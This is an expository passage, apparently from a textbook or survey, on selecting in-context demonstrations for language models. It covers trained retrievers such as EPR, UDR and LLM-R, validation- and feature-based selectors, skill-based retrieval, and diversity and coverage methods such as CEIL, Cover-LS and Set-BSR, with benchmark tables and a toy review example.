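When an example's correct output is known, researchers can use a language model to measure directly how much a demonstration helps, instead of relying on similarity as a proxy. Rubin and colleagues used these measurements to train a retriever called EPR (Efficient Prompt Retriever).

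For each training example (x, y), they used BM25 to find 50 other examples whose outputs resembled y. They then placed each candidate e alone in a prompt for GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters, and recorded the probability of the correct output:

s(e) = P(y | e, x).

The five highest-scoring candidates became positives, and the five lowest-scoring became negatives. Because all 50 candidates have outputs similar to y, even the negatives look plausible, so the retriever has to learn finer distinctions than whether an example looks similar.

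EPR has one encoder, E_X, for queries and another, E_P, for demonstrations. It measures similarity as sim(x, e) = E_X(x) · E_P(e). Training minimises a contrastive loss,

ℒ = −log [exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(x, eⱼ⁻)))],

where e⁺ is a positive for x. The negatives eⱼ⁻ are one low-scoring candidate for x and the examples drawn for other inputs in the same training batch. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as the positive's similarity rises above that of every negative. Once trained, EPR compares embeddings just as KATE does, so choosing demonstrations for a new query requires no calls to the language model.

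Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three datasets. In BREAK, the model must split a question into steps. In MTOP and SMCalFlow, it must turn a request such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal command. The last row of the table shows an upper bound, where GPT-Neo had access to the correct answer when choosing demonstrations.

| Selector | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
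| Sentence embeddings | 21.6% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| BM25 | 26.0% | 52.9% | 46.1% |
| EPR | 31.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Choice using the correct answer | 43.1% | 71.6% | 73.7% |

Training helped, but most of the improvement over random choice came from BM25 alone. The gap between the last two rows shows that the pool held better demonstrations than EPR retrieved, especially for SMCalFlow. The demonstrations EPR retrieved also worked for larger models that were not used in its training. On 1,000 MTOP items, GPT-3 scored 62.6% with EPR and 52.5% with BM25.

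Retrieval matters so much on these tasks because the prompt can supply a template for the answer. Rubin and colleagues masked names and other details and checked whether the structure of each output already appeared in a demonstration. On MTOP it did in 84.5% of cases, and 71.6% of those outputs were correct, compared with 23.4% of the outputs with a new structure. Requests with a matching template in the pool may also be easier, which would account for part of the difference. For the question "Give the code of the airport with the least flights", EPR's top result was a question about the code of the city with the most students, which has a different subject but involves nearly the same steps.

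EPR needs a separate retriever for each task. Li and colleagues trained a single one, UDR (Unified Demonstration Retriever), on about 40 tasks, adding a short task instruction to each text before embedding it. They also made two changes to the training. EPR sorts candidates into good and bad, whereas UDR learns from their full ranking. For each pair in which candidate zᵢ ranks above zⱼ, its loss includes the term

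[1/r(zᵢ) − 1/r(zⱼ)] × log(1 + exp(sim(x, zⱼ) − sim(x, zᵢ))),

where r is a candidate's rank. Confusing the first candidate with the tenth has a weight of 0.9, and confusing the ninth with the tenth has a weight of only about 0.01. The other change concerns where candidates come from. EPR considers only examples with similar outputs, which can exclude one that uses the right logic but has a different-looking answer. UDR therefore repeatedly searches the whole pool with its partly trained retriever and has the language model score what it finds.

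Wang and colleagues took a similar approach with LLM-R, using LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, but added an intermediate step. The language model's probabilities vary widely across candidates for some training inputs and little for others, which makes them hard to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained a reward model, which reads the query, the correct answer and the candidate together, to reproduce the language model's preferences. They then trained a faster retriever, which doesn't need the answer, to imitate the reward model's scores.

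| Selector | 19 classification and multiple-choice tasks, GPT-Neo | 30 tasks of various kinds, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.3 | 57.9 |
| BM25 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Sentence embeddings | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| EPR | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| UDR | 73.2 | – |
| LLM-R | – | 66.5 |

LLM-R did well on average but poorly on some tasks. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, it did worse than random choice. Many SQuAD questions are about the same passage, so the retriever often returned examples that were nearly alike. Selection also matters less for stronger models, as a later section discusses. LLM-R beat BM25 by 7.4 points with GPT-Neo but by only 0.4 with GPT-3.5-turbo.

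### What trained retrievers learn

UDR's result on MNLI, a three-label test of whether one sentence implies another, is surprisingly good. GPT-Neo scored 34.1% with random demonstrations, 38.0% with sentence embeddings and 73.8% with UDR. UDR may have found examples that made the task clear to GPT-Neo, or it may have learned to predict the label itself and passed it on by choosing demonstrations with that label.

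Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, studied EPR on ten datasets and found evidence for the second explanation. They proposed that a retriever learns during training which level of similarity suits the task, from surface wording to meaning, and learns to prefer examples whose outputs resemble the query's unknown output.

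To test the first idea, they compared EPR's embeddings with those from each of the 12 layers of BERT, the 2018 encoder that EPR starts from. They measured whether the two sets of embeddings place the same examples close together. Earlier research had found that BERT's lower layers mostly represent surface features, the middle layers grammar and the upper layers meaning. EPR resembled different layers on different tasks. It was closer to the lower layers when the task was turning English into shell commands, where BM25 also beats embeddings.

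Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the second idea by examining EPR's training data and the examples it retrieved. In the training data, the positives had outputs much closer to the query's correct output than the negatives did. The examples EPR retrieved also matched that output more often than those chosen by BM25, by plain embeddings or at random, and the difference was clearest in classification. The pattern held when GPT-2 XL or Llama 3 replaced GPT-Neo. They conclude that part of EPR's success comes from implicitly predicting the answer during retrieval.

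They then built a simple selector around each idea. One blends the similarities from several BERT layers and uses no labels. The other skips the language model's feedback and fine-tunes the encoder directly on the pool's labels, much as Liu and colleagues' sentiment encoder had been. These are the average accuracies with GPT-Neo on five classification and multiple-choice tasks:

| Selector | Average accuracy |
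|---|---|
| Random | 46.67% |
| Nearest neighbours by BERT embedding | 47.94% |
| Blend of BERT layers | 49.36% |
| EPR | 55.65% |
| Encoder fine-tuned on the labels | 61.06% |

Blending the layers improved on plain embeddings by about 1.5 points, while training on the labels improved on them by 13 points and beat EPR without its compute-heavy scoring. In classification, a trained retriever therefore seems to help mostly by predicting the label. Label prediction probably also explains much of UDR's result on MNLI, though only a vote among the neighbours' labels would show how much GPT-Neo added.

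On the five tasks with open-ended answers, however, the encoder trained on outputs averaged 48.80%, little better than the blend's 48.59% and well below EPR's 53.43%. A formal command is harder to predict than one of three labels, and feedback from the language model helps more.

A retriever that predicts labels should transfer badly to tasks with other labels. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained EPR on one task and used it on another, it generally did worse than the label-free blend. LLM-R appears to be an exception. It averaged 81.7% on four datasets left out of its training, compared with 76.3% for the best general-purpose embedding, but it had trained on closely related tasks. One of the four is an inference dataset, and LLM-R had already trained on others.

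### Trying out candidates before using them

A selector can also test demonstrations when a query arrives, without training a retriever. Because the query's answer is unknown, *D.Va* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests them on the query's nearest neighbour in the pool, whose answer is known.

D.Va (short for "demonstration validation") retrieves the 30 examples nearest to the query and sets aside the closest, (x_v, y_v), as a validation example. It then tries each of the other 29 as a demonstration d and computes

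ℒ_v = −log P(y_v | d, x_v),

which is low if d helps the model to give the neighbour's correct answer. Since the neighbour and the query x_t may differ, D.Va adds a correction,

ε = −log [P(x_t | d) / P(x_v | d)],

which is low if d makes the text of the query more probable than the text of the neighbour. The researchers rely here on earlier findings that models tend to answer questions better when they find the wording more predictable. The final score is 0.4ℒ_v + 0.6ε, and the eight candidates with the lowest scores go into the prompt.

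| Selector | Llama-3.2-1B, average of 8 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, average of 8 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.55% | 64.91% | 73.46% |
| BM25 | 64.44% | 72.31% | 67.73% |
| Nearest neighbours by embedding | 64.88% | 72.31% | 69.21% |
| D.Va | 69.32% | 75.42% | 73.55% |

These 2024 models gained a lot from similar demonstrations on average, and D.Va added another three or four points. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, choosing similar examples lowered the larger model's score by four to six points compared with random choice, and D.Va only made up the loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found a drop with GPT-Neo, from 42.34% with random demonstrations to 35.87% with nearest neighbours. If similar questions were merely unhelpful, they should do about as well as random ones, so the drop suggests that something in them, perhaps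 their answers, pushed the model towards wrong answers.

Testing a candidate demonstration on a neighbour of the query shows whether it helps with that neighbour, but can't reveal a misleading feature that the neighbour shares with the query. In the review pool, the nearest neighbour of "The soup was wonderful" is a soup complaint, say C. Of the remaining reviews, D, the other soup complaint, is the most likely to help a model label C correctly. The first part of D.Va's score would therefore favour D, which supports the soup cue, and only the correction could offset this.

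### Features inside the model

EPR and D.Va measure how a demonstration changes a model's output. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the internal activity that accompanies useful demonstrations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret individual features, such as one that responds to a particular topic.

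The method starts with 64 labelled queries and 32 random sets of demonstrations for each. For classification, Hao and colleagues define the margin G as the log probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong one. The utility of a set E for a query q is

U(q, E) = G(q, E) − G(q, ∅),

the improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations. They then compare every two sets for the same query, which makes 31,744 pairs in all. A feature gets a high positive weight if it tends to be more active with the better set of each pair, and a negative weight if it tends to be more active with the worse one.

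Scoring every possible set this way would take far too long, so the practical selector scores examples individually. It computes the cosine similarity between the query's features and those of each pool example, using only the features with large positive or negative weights. It combines this with the cosine similarity over all features, and lowers the score of an example that resembles one already chosen.

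In restaurant reviews, the feature with the largest weight responded to definite judgements about one aspect of a meal, such as favourable comments on the desserts. In laptop reviews, the feature with the largest weight responded to generic praise such as "works great" and was more active with the worse sets of demonstrations. These two datasets had the most important features in common, but shared only 207 of the 1,841 that mattered for either. Of the features that mattered for exactly two of the four datasets, 44% were associated with better demonstrations on one and worse demonstrations on the other. These results suggest that no single internal feature marks a good demonstration across tasks.

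With four demonstrations, PULSE averaged 77.34% across four classification datasets on Gemma2-2B and 80.77% on Llama3.1-8B. Sentence embeddings averaged 73.45% and 78.46%, and random choice averaged 67.02% and 74.31%. However, the particular features seem to account for little of this improvement. When Hao and colleagues ranked examples by the weighted features alone, Gemma2-2B scored 73.46%. It scored 72.14% with randomly selected features and 71.31% with the features with the smallest weights.

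The method made a bigger difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With four demonstrations, Llama3.1-8B scored 49.20% with random examples, 43.82% with sentence embeddings and 54.66% with PULSE. A retriever trained in the style of EPR scored 44.53%, but the researchers gave it just 128 training queries, far fewer than Rubin and colleagues had used. With eight demonstrations, sentence embeddings were slightly better than random choice, so choosing similar examples doesn't always hurt on this dataset. But an embedding of a question mostly reflects its topic, and two problems about apples may require quite different calculations.

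### Matching the skill instead of the wording

If surface wording misleads the retriever, one remedy is to remove it before computing similarity. An, Zhou and colleagues (2023) do this in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* with a method called Skill-KNN. They mainly studied turning questions about a database into SQL queries. Demonstrations are useful for this task when they need the same operations as the new question, but ordinary retrieval finds questions that mention the same things.

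Skill-KNN adds a rewriting step to KATE. The researchers wrote descriptions by hand of the skills needed for 16 examples. For a question about how many colleges a football team's players came from, the description is "we need to join two tables and count the number of distinct values". A language model uses these 16 as demonstrations and writes a similar description for every other example in the pool and for each query. An ordinary encoder embeds the descriptions, and the selector takes the examples whose descriptions are nearest to the query's. Because the descriptions leave out subject matter such as football and colleges, it can't affect the ranking.

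The descriptions vary somewhat with the order of the 16 handwritten examples, so An and colleagues also tried generating several descriptions per input, using different orders. One variant averages the embeddings of each input's descriptions. Another compares the query with a candidate example using the most similar pair of descriptions, one from each.

The table shows the share of correct database queries on Spider, a dataset whose test questions concern databases that don't appear in the pool.

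| Selector | text-chat-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9% | 76.1% |
| Nearest neighbours by sentence embedding | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Skill-KNN, basic version | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| Skill-KNN, best version | 78.3% | 82.7% |

Similarity between the original questions barely helped here, even with GPT-4. The best method that used the original questions, which also rewarded variety, reached 74.6% with text-chat-davinci-002. Skill-KNN reached 78.3%, close to the 78.6% from a selector that had access to the correct query. Skill-KNN's figure is favourable because the researchers picked the best of several versions after testing, but the basic version also beat every method based on the original wording. On BIRD, a harder set of database questions, Skill-KNN scored 38.9%, only slightly above the 38.3% for ordinary retrieval.

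Skill-KNN works because the 16 descriptions leave out irrelevant features. They mention joins and counts but not football, and whoever writes them must already know which features matter. The method also needs queries that require different skills. All six reviews in the small pool require the same skill, judging whether the writer was pleased, so accurate descriptions would be identical and every review would be equally similar to the query.

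## Choosing a set that is varied or covers the query's parts

A selector that scores examples one at a time tends to fill the prompt with near-duplicates. Each score depends only on the example and the query, so if one example scores highly, a close paraphrase does too, and the selector takes both. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) illustrates this with a request to add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. Selection by similarity returns one request for a meeting with Jim tomorrow and another for an appointment with Jim tomorrow. Neither shows how to look up a manager, although a less similar request about a meeting with Doug and his boss does.

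When two demonstrations are near-duplicates, the second takes up space and adds little information. It may also strengthen a spurious cue, as the two soup complaints do in the review pool, or repeat the first one's mistake. A selector can avoid near-duplicates by choosing demonstrations that are varied or that cover different parts of the query.

### Trading similarity against variety

The simplest diverse selector builds its set one example at a time. If S is the set chosen so far and q is the query, it adds the example x with the highest value of

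a × sim(x, q) + (1 − a) × [1 − average of sim(x, s) over all s in S].

The first term rewards similarity to the query, and the second rewards distance from the examples already chosen. For the first pick, S is empty and only similarity counts. Setting a = 1 gives nearest-neighbour retrieval, and lower values give more variety.

Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) use this version in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*. It resembles maximal marginal relevance (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998), but penalises a candidate's average similarity to the examples already chosen rather than its similarity to the closest one. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) uses maximal marginal relevance as its diversity selector.

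In the review pool, the query is "The soup was wonderful". With word overlap as the similarity measure, C and D tie for first place at 0.60, and the selector takes C because it comes first. With a = 0.5, the remaining reviews score as follows:

| | Review | Label | Overlap with query | Overlap with C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A wonderful film | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.58 |
| B | The acting was superb | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
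| D | The soup was salty | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| E | A dull film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F | The pasta was superb | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

B, D, E and F resemble C exactly as much as they resemble the query, so the two terms cancel. Only A shares a word with the query that C lacks. The selector therefore picks C and A, which have different labels, whereas selecting by similarity alone would have given two soup complaints, both labelled 0.

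But C and A still fit both "positive" and "about a film". Variety has removed the repetition and left the ambiguity.

Choosing more examples doesn't necessarily help. The third pick is D, with a score of 0.65. D nearly duplicates C but has nothing in common with A, which lowers its average similarity. B and F then tie at 0.56. If the selector takes B, the prompt contains A, B, C and D, the same four ambiguous reviews as in the first section. If it takes F, the prompt still fits the soup rule from the previous section (0 if the word *soup* appears, otherwise 1). Including E would rule out the soup rule, but E comes last.

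Changing the value of a doesn't solve this either. The second pick is D when a is above about 0.58, and A at any lower value above zero. E can't come second, because A is just as far from C and closer to the query.

### Scoring a whole set with a determinant

A determinantal point process, or DPP, gives a score to a whole set. It starts from a matrix L whose entry Lᵢⱼ is the similarity between examples i and j. The probability of choosing a set S is proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the part of the matrix that concerns S. For two examples that each have similarity 1 with themselves and similarity s with each other,

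det(L_S) = 1 − s².

The determinant is 0 for two identical examples and 1 for two with nothing in common. When similarity is measured by word overlap, it is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for C and D, and 1 for C and A. If the similarities are dot products of embeddings, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span, which shrinks as their directions become more similar.

A plain DPP ignores the query. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, add a relevance score rᵢ for each example in a method called CEIL, which looks for the set with the highest value of

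(1/λ) Σ rᵢ + log det(L_S),

where the sum runs over the examples in S. A small λ favours relevance, and a large one favours variety. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so CEIL retrieves, say, the 100 nearest examples and repeatedly adds whichever raises the score most.

Like EPR, CEIL learns its embeddings from a language model's behaviour, but it learns from whole sets of examples. For each training query, Ye and colleagues drew 50 random sets of 16 examples from the query's nearest neighbours. They recorded the probability that GPT-Neo gave the correct answer with each set in the prompt, then trained the encoders to score better sets above worse ones, by a margin that grew with the difference in rank. They started training from EPR's encoder, because starting from plain BERT worked much worse.

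The table gives average scores on 12 datasets with GPT-Neo, the 2021 model.

| Selector | Average |
|---|---|
| Random | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours by BERT embedding | 45.7 |
| DPP on the same embeddings, without training | 45.4 |
| EPR | 53.4 |
| CEIL | 56.8 |

Without training, the DPP did no better than nearest neighbours, so variety in the embeddings did not help by itself. Training produced most of CEIL's advantage. Ye and colleagues separated the effects of training and the DPP on six datasets. EPR averaged 56.7, nearest neighbours chosen with CEIL's encoder averaged 60.3, and adding the DPP raised this only to 60.7. Part of the benefit of training may again come from label prediction, since two of CEIL's largest gains over untrained methods were on inference datasets with two or three possible labels.

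The best λ depended on the task. Ye and colleagues found variety more useful for inference and for writing formal commands, and relevance more useful for sentiment.

### Covering the structures an answer needs

Coverage has a clear purpose when an answer consists of parts. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) studies requests whose formal translation combines familiar pieces in a new way. For example, the pool may include "Book a meeting with Jake" and "Who is Jake's supervisor?" but no request for a meeting with someone's supervisor, so no single example is close enough to serve as a template.

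Their method, Cover-LS, selects examples that supply the pieces:

1. Fine-tune T5, a smaller language model, on the pool to translate requests into programs. Names and numbers become placeholders.
2. For a new request, have T5 predict one or more likely programs.
3. Break each predicted program into local structures, which are small connected pieces of its syntax tree, such as a function with its argument. Sort them from largest to smallest.
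4. For the largest structure not yet covered, retrieve the example most similar to the request among those containing that structure.
5. Cross off every structure that this example contains, and remove from the pool all examples whose programs have the same form.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the prompt is full, going through the structures again if necessary.

The method assumes that T5 predicts the pieces of a program correctly more often than the whole program. A simpler variant, Cover-Utt, chooses examples that cover the words of the request, so it doesn't need T5's prediction. Levy and colleagues also tested a DPP that compares examples by their program structures.

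They gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, up to 24 demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of programs it got exactly right on questions about US geography (GeoQuery) and on calendar requests (SMCalFlow-CS). The calendar requests in the test combine creating an event with looking up someone's place in an organisation. The pool contained 0, 8 or 32 examples that combined the two.

| Selector | GeoQuery, new program forms | GeoQuery, longer programs | Calendar, 0 combined | Calendar, 8 combined | Calendar, 32 combined |
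|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.7 | 30.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (BM25) | 78.0 | 64.3 | 17.0 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| DPP on structures | 81.2 | 74.3 | 34.7 | 44.0 | 59.7 |
| Cover-Utt | 82.1 | 73.7 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 69.7 |
| Cover-LS | 85.3 | 72.7 | 0.3 | 53.3 | 73.5 |

These figures are averages of three runs on 100 questions each, so differences of two or three points mean little. On the calendar requests, however, the gains over nearest neighbours are much larger, and a single run on the full test sets confirmed them. With 32 combined examples in the pool, Cover-LS scored 75.1% and nearest neighbours scored 49.6%.

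Cover-LS failed when the pool had no combined examples. T5 had never seen such a request and got none of the programs right, so Cover-LS chose demonstrations to cover the wrong structures. Choosing demonstrations that covered the request's words worked far better in this setting.

Coverage may help because it puts more of the correct program's structures in the prompt. With eight combined examples in the pool, the demonstrations chosen by Cover-LS contained 86.8% of those structures, compared with 70.0% for nearest neighbours. Levy and colleagues found that four demonstrations from Cover-LS worked about as well as 24 nearest neighbours. On ordinary questions, which resemble the pool, Cover-LS gained only 2.4 points on GeoQuery and 4.3 on the calendar data.

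Their DPP beat nearest neighbours on all five of these tests, while the untrained DPP in the CEIL experiments gained nothing on average. The two experiments used different tasks and also measured variety differently, since the first method compares program structures and the second compares general embeddings. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* criticises earlier diversity methods for measuring variety only at the surface of an embedding space.

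### Covering the query's tokens

Cover-LS needs a trained model and a formal language. Gupta and colleagues wanted a method that works without either. Their selector, Set-BSR, gives each token of a text its own embedding, which depends on the tokens around it. If xᵢ is the embedding of the query's i-th token and zⱼ is the embedding of the j-th token in example z, then

c(i, z) = maxⱼ xᵢ · zⱼ

measures how well z covers token i. Averaging c(i, z) over the query's tokens gives BERTScore-Recall, or BSR, a score for a single example. The word "recall" means that the score counts how much of the query appears in the example and ignores anything extra in the example. Set-BSR extends this to a set Z by giving each token credit only for its best match:

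Set-BSR(Z) = (1/|x|) Σᵢ max c(i, z) over all z in Z,

where |x| is the number of tokens in the query. A second example that covers the same tokens equally well adds nothing.

Checking every possible set would take too long, but a greedy procedure works well because the score has diminishing returns. Adding z to Z raises the credit for token i only if c(i, z) exceeds the best match so far, and then by the difference. The best match can only improve as Z grows, so adding z later never raises the score more than adding it earlier would have. A score with this property is called submodular. If it also starts at zero and never falls, then by a 1978 theorem, adding the most useful example at each step reaches at least about 63% of the best possible score. When no remaining example improves coverage, Set-BSR keeps the examples it has chosen and starts covering the query again from scratch.

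The table gives average accuracy on datasets whose answers are formal commands or queries, including versions with new combinations. Each model received eight demonstrations when that many fit. Gupta and colleagues trained EPR and CEIL with GPT-Neo for every column.

| Selector | GPT-Neo-2.7B (2021) | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.5 | 13.0 | 20.7 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.8 | 44.9 | 53.4 |
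| BM25 | 31.2 | 50.3 | 60.9 |
| BSR, one example at a time | 34.1 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| Set-BSR | 35.8 | 60.1 | 70.3 |
| EPR | 38.3 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
| CEIL | 38.1 | 51.2 | 64.0 |

With GPT-Neo, Set-BSR beat the other untrained methods but not the two trained ones, EPR and CEIL. With the stronger models it beat them all, partly because EPR and CEIL had been trained to choose examples that helped a different model. Choosing examples as a set added 1.7 points to BSR with GPT-Neo and 9.1 with Codex, possibly because a stronger model is better at combining pieces from separate demonstrations.

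Much of this gain comes from new combinations. On calendar requests like those in Levy and colleagues' test, with 32 combined examples in the pool, Codex scored 11.9% with cosine similarity, 31.5% with BSR and 61.2% with Set-BSR. On ordinary calendar requests, it scored 72.5% with BSR and 75.7% with Set-BSR.

Choosing a set for coverage can also lower accuracy sharply. On SST-2, the film-review test, GPT-Neo scored 90.9% with BSR, 86.9% with random examples and 61.5% with Set-BSR. Gupta and colleagues identify two weaknesses that could explain this. Once the first example covers most of the query, later ones need only contain the leftover tokens, even if they are otherwise irrelevant. Token embeddings can also cover only what the text states explicitly, so the selection may miss an important feature that takes some reasoning to find.

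Results also depend on which parts of the query the examples cover. With Codex, covering single words under BM25 lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.4%, while covering phrases of up to four words raised it from 59.1% to 64.5%. Cover-Utt got good results with single words, but it also ranks matching examples by similarity to the whole request and removes repeated program forms.

Set-BSR did much better on two other classification tests, but choosing examples as a set contributed little. On MNLI, GPT-Neo scored 78.6% with Set-BSR and 44.0% with cosine similarity. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, it scored 74.9% and 52.5%. Plain BSR did about as well as Set-BSR, with 76.7% on MNLI and 75% on PAWS. The encoder that both methods used had also trained on MNLI's labels, so on that dataset it may have retrieved examples with the query's label.

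### Covering the review query

In the review pool, if the query's parts are its four words, C covers "the", "soup" and "was", and A adds "wonderful", so C and A together cover the whole query. The diversity rule picked the same pair with a = 0.5, and the pair fits "about a film" just as well as before.

If the selector then starts over, as Set-BSR does, it picks D for its three shared words and then B or F. This again gives A, C and D with either B or F. Selecting by coverage, like selecting by similarity, leaves out E, the only review that contradicts the soup rule.

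This is a general limitation of covering the query's parts when the task itself is unclear. In a calendar request, each part of the text corresponds to a part of the answer, so an example containing that part is likely to be useful. In the reviews, it is unclear which feature determines the label. An example can resolve this without sharing anything with the query, but a selector that counts shared parts gives it a score of zero.

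### Estimating how much variety a set leaves out

Another way to measure coverage is to compare the set with the pool. Unseen coverage selection (*UCS*; Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the pool into clusters of similar examples and favours sets that seem to represent many clusters. It is designed to supplement other selectors.

UCS embeds each input with the language model that will answer the queries. It then represents each embedding as a combination of learned patterns and groups examples whose combinations are similar. An example that fits no group becomes its own group.

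To score a set S, UCS adds the number of clusters in S to an estimate of how many new clusters would turn up if one drew more examples from the pool. The estimate uses a method from 1953, known as Good–Turing, that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If many species in a sample appear only once, many others are probably still missing. Let f₁ be the number of clusters that appear exactly once in S, f₂ the number that appear twice, and so on. For a second sample as large as the first, the basic estimate is

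f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

UCS reduces the weight of the later terms, which are unreliable, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose ten demonstrations come from ten different clusters. Then f₁ = 10, and the basic score is 10 seen clusters plus an estimated 10 unseen, or 20. If they instead come from five clusters, with two from each, then f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 5. The estimate of unseen clusters is negative, so UCS sets it to zero and the score is 5. UCS adds a multiple of this score to the original selector's score.

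Xin and colleagues tested UCS with ten demonstrations on three datasets for recognising what a user wants, such as reporting a lost bank card. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024. UCS helped most when added to vote-k, which chooses one fixed set for all queries (see the next section). The average gain over the nine pairs of model and dataset was 2.1 points, and the largest was 6.2. The average gain was 0.6 points when UCS was added to a DPP and 0.8 when it was added to a selector based on information theory.

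Selectors that adapt to the query left little repetition for UCS to remove. On one dataset, the DPP's ten demonstrations came from an average of 9.6 clusters, and UCS raised that average to 9.9. UCS didn't increase the number of clusters with the information-theory selector, so better coverage can't explain the small gain there.

Xin and colleagues also report a gain of 12.5 points over the DPP on a reasoning task about tracking shuffled objects. The test had only 40 questions, so the gain equals an average of five more correct answers per run.

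The clusters are a crude measure of variety. On the banking dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B, a single cluster contained 8,970 of about 10,000 examples. Some of the small clusters made sense, such as one containing only messages from customers who couldn't verify their identity. But UCS treats all the examples in the large cluster as the same kind, even though they must include many different requests.

### Where variety helps and where it hurts

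Xiao and colleagues compared diversity with similarity across several kinds of task. They tested random choice, nearest neighbours, and the greedy rule with a = 0.5, which the table calls "mixed". They also tested a "varied subset" method, which first picks 100 examples that differ from one another and then retrieves each query's nearest neighbours from those. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with four demonstrations:

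| Task | Random | Nearest | Varied subset | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 84.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| GSM-Plus-Mini (altered school mathematics) | 66.9 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| GeoQuery (database queries) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
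| SQuAD (reading) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| SciQ (reading) | 74.0 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on harder tasks. The GeoQuery results clearly support this, as adding variety to similarity gained 8.3 points, and 10.9 points with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But too much variety was harmful, since random examples and the varied subset did far worse than nearest neighbours. This agrees with the results for Cover-LS. The model needs examples of the query's particular structures, and repeating one structure wastes space.

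On SQuAD, however, adding variety to similarity didn't help, and random examples beat both methods that favour similarity. Xiao and colleagues count random choice as a diverse method, but they found that it also won with only one demonstration, by 68.6% to 67.0%. A prompt with one demonstration can't have variety among its examples, so at least part of the problem on SQuAD must come from the similar example itself.

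They suspect that irrelevant text in SQuAD's passages misleads both the retriever and the model. To test this, they had DeepSeek-R1 trim the passages in both the demonstrations and the queries, keeping only material relevant to the answer. With four demonstrations, random choice's lead over nearest neighbours fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. This supports their explanation, though the trimming also made the task easier.

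The other differences are small. All four selectors were within half a point of one another on GSM8K and within 0.3 points on sentiment in Amazon product reviews. Xiao and colleagues also varied a from 0.1 to 1 with two smaller models, and compared average accuracy between the five higher and five lower values. Less variety was better by 0.4 points on SST-2, and more variety was better by 0.5 points on SciQ. Both results fit their conclusion, but the effects are tiny.

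They report that harder questions within a task also benefit more. They fine-tuned a model and called a question hard if that model still got it wrong. On GeoQuery, the mixed rule gained about 5 points over nearest neighbours on easy questions and 11 on hard ones. On SQuAD, it lost 0.9 points on easy questions and gained 2.2 on hard ones. However, the SQuAD results include only 135 hard questions, so the gain on those was five extra correct answers with Gemma-2-9B and one with Llama-3.1-8B.

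### A theoretical account

Xiao and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that adding variety can help. They represent each problem by a list e of zeros and ones, where a 1 means the problem requires a particular skill. The correct output, y = θ · e, is the sum of the numbers that θ assigns to the required skills. The language model must infer these numbers from the demonstrations.

With fewer demonstrations than skills, many choices of θ fit the demonstrations exactly. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model uses the shortest one, θ̂, meaning the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. Its error on a query e_q is then

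[(θ − θ̂) · e_q]².

Under this assumption, a skill that appears in no demonstration gets the value zero, so it adds nothing to the model's answer when a query needs it.

The first theorem, on coverage, assumes that each demonstration includes at most half of the query's skills, along with some irrelevant ones. The two demonstrations nearest to the query may include the same half. The mixed rule picks a second demonstration with the other half, and has a lower expected error for every a strictly between 0 and 1.

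In the second theorem, each of the most similar demonstrations includes all but one of the query's skills, plus one irrelevant skill. Xiao and colleagues say the mixed rule has lower error because it chooses demonstrations with different irrelevant skills, and they call this a benefit beyond coverage. If both demonstrations include the same irrelevant skill, the shortest solution attributes more of the outputs to that skill. The proof requires a to be at least 1 − 1/l, where l is the number of skills in the query, so similarity must count for much more than variety when l is large.

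This second case resembles a spurious cue, since effects of the relevant features are wrongly attributed to a shared irrelevant one. In the review pool, C and D share "soup" in the same way. Varying the irrelevant features should weaken such a cue. But the selector in the theorem is given the true list of skills. A real selector has only wording or embeddings to work from, so it can't identify the irrelevant features.

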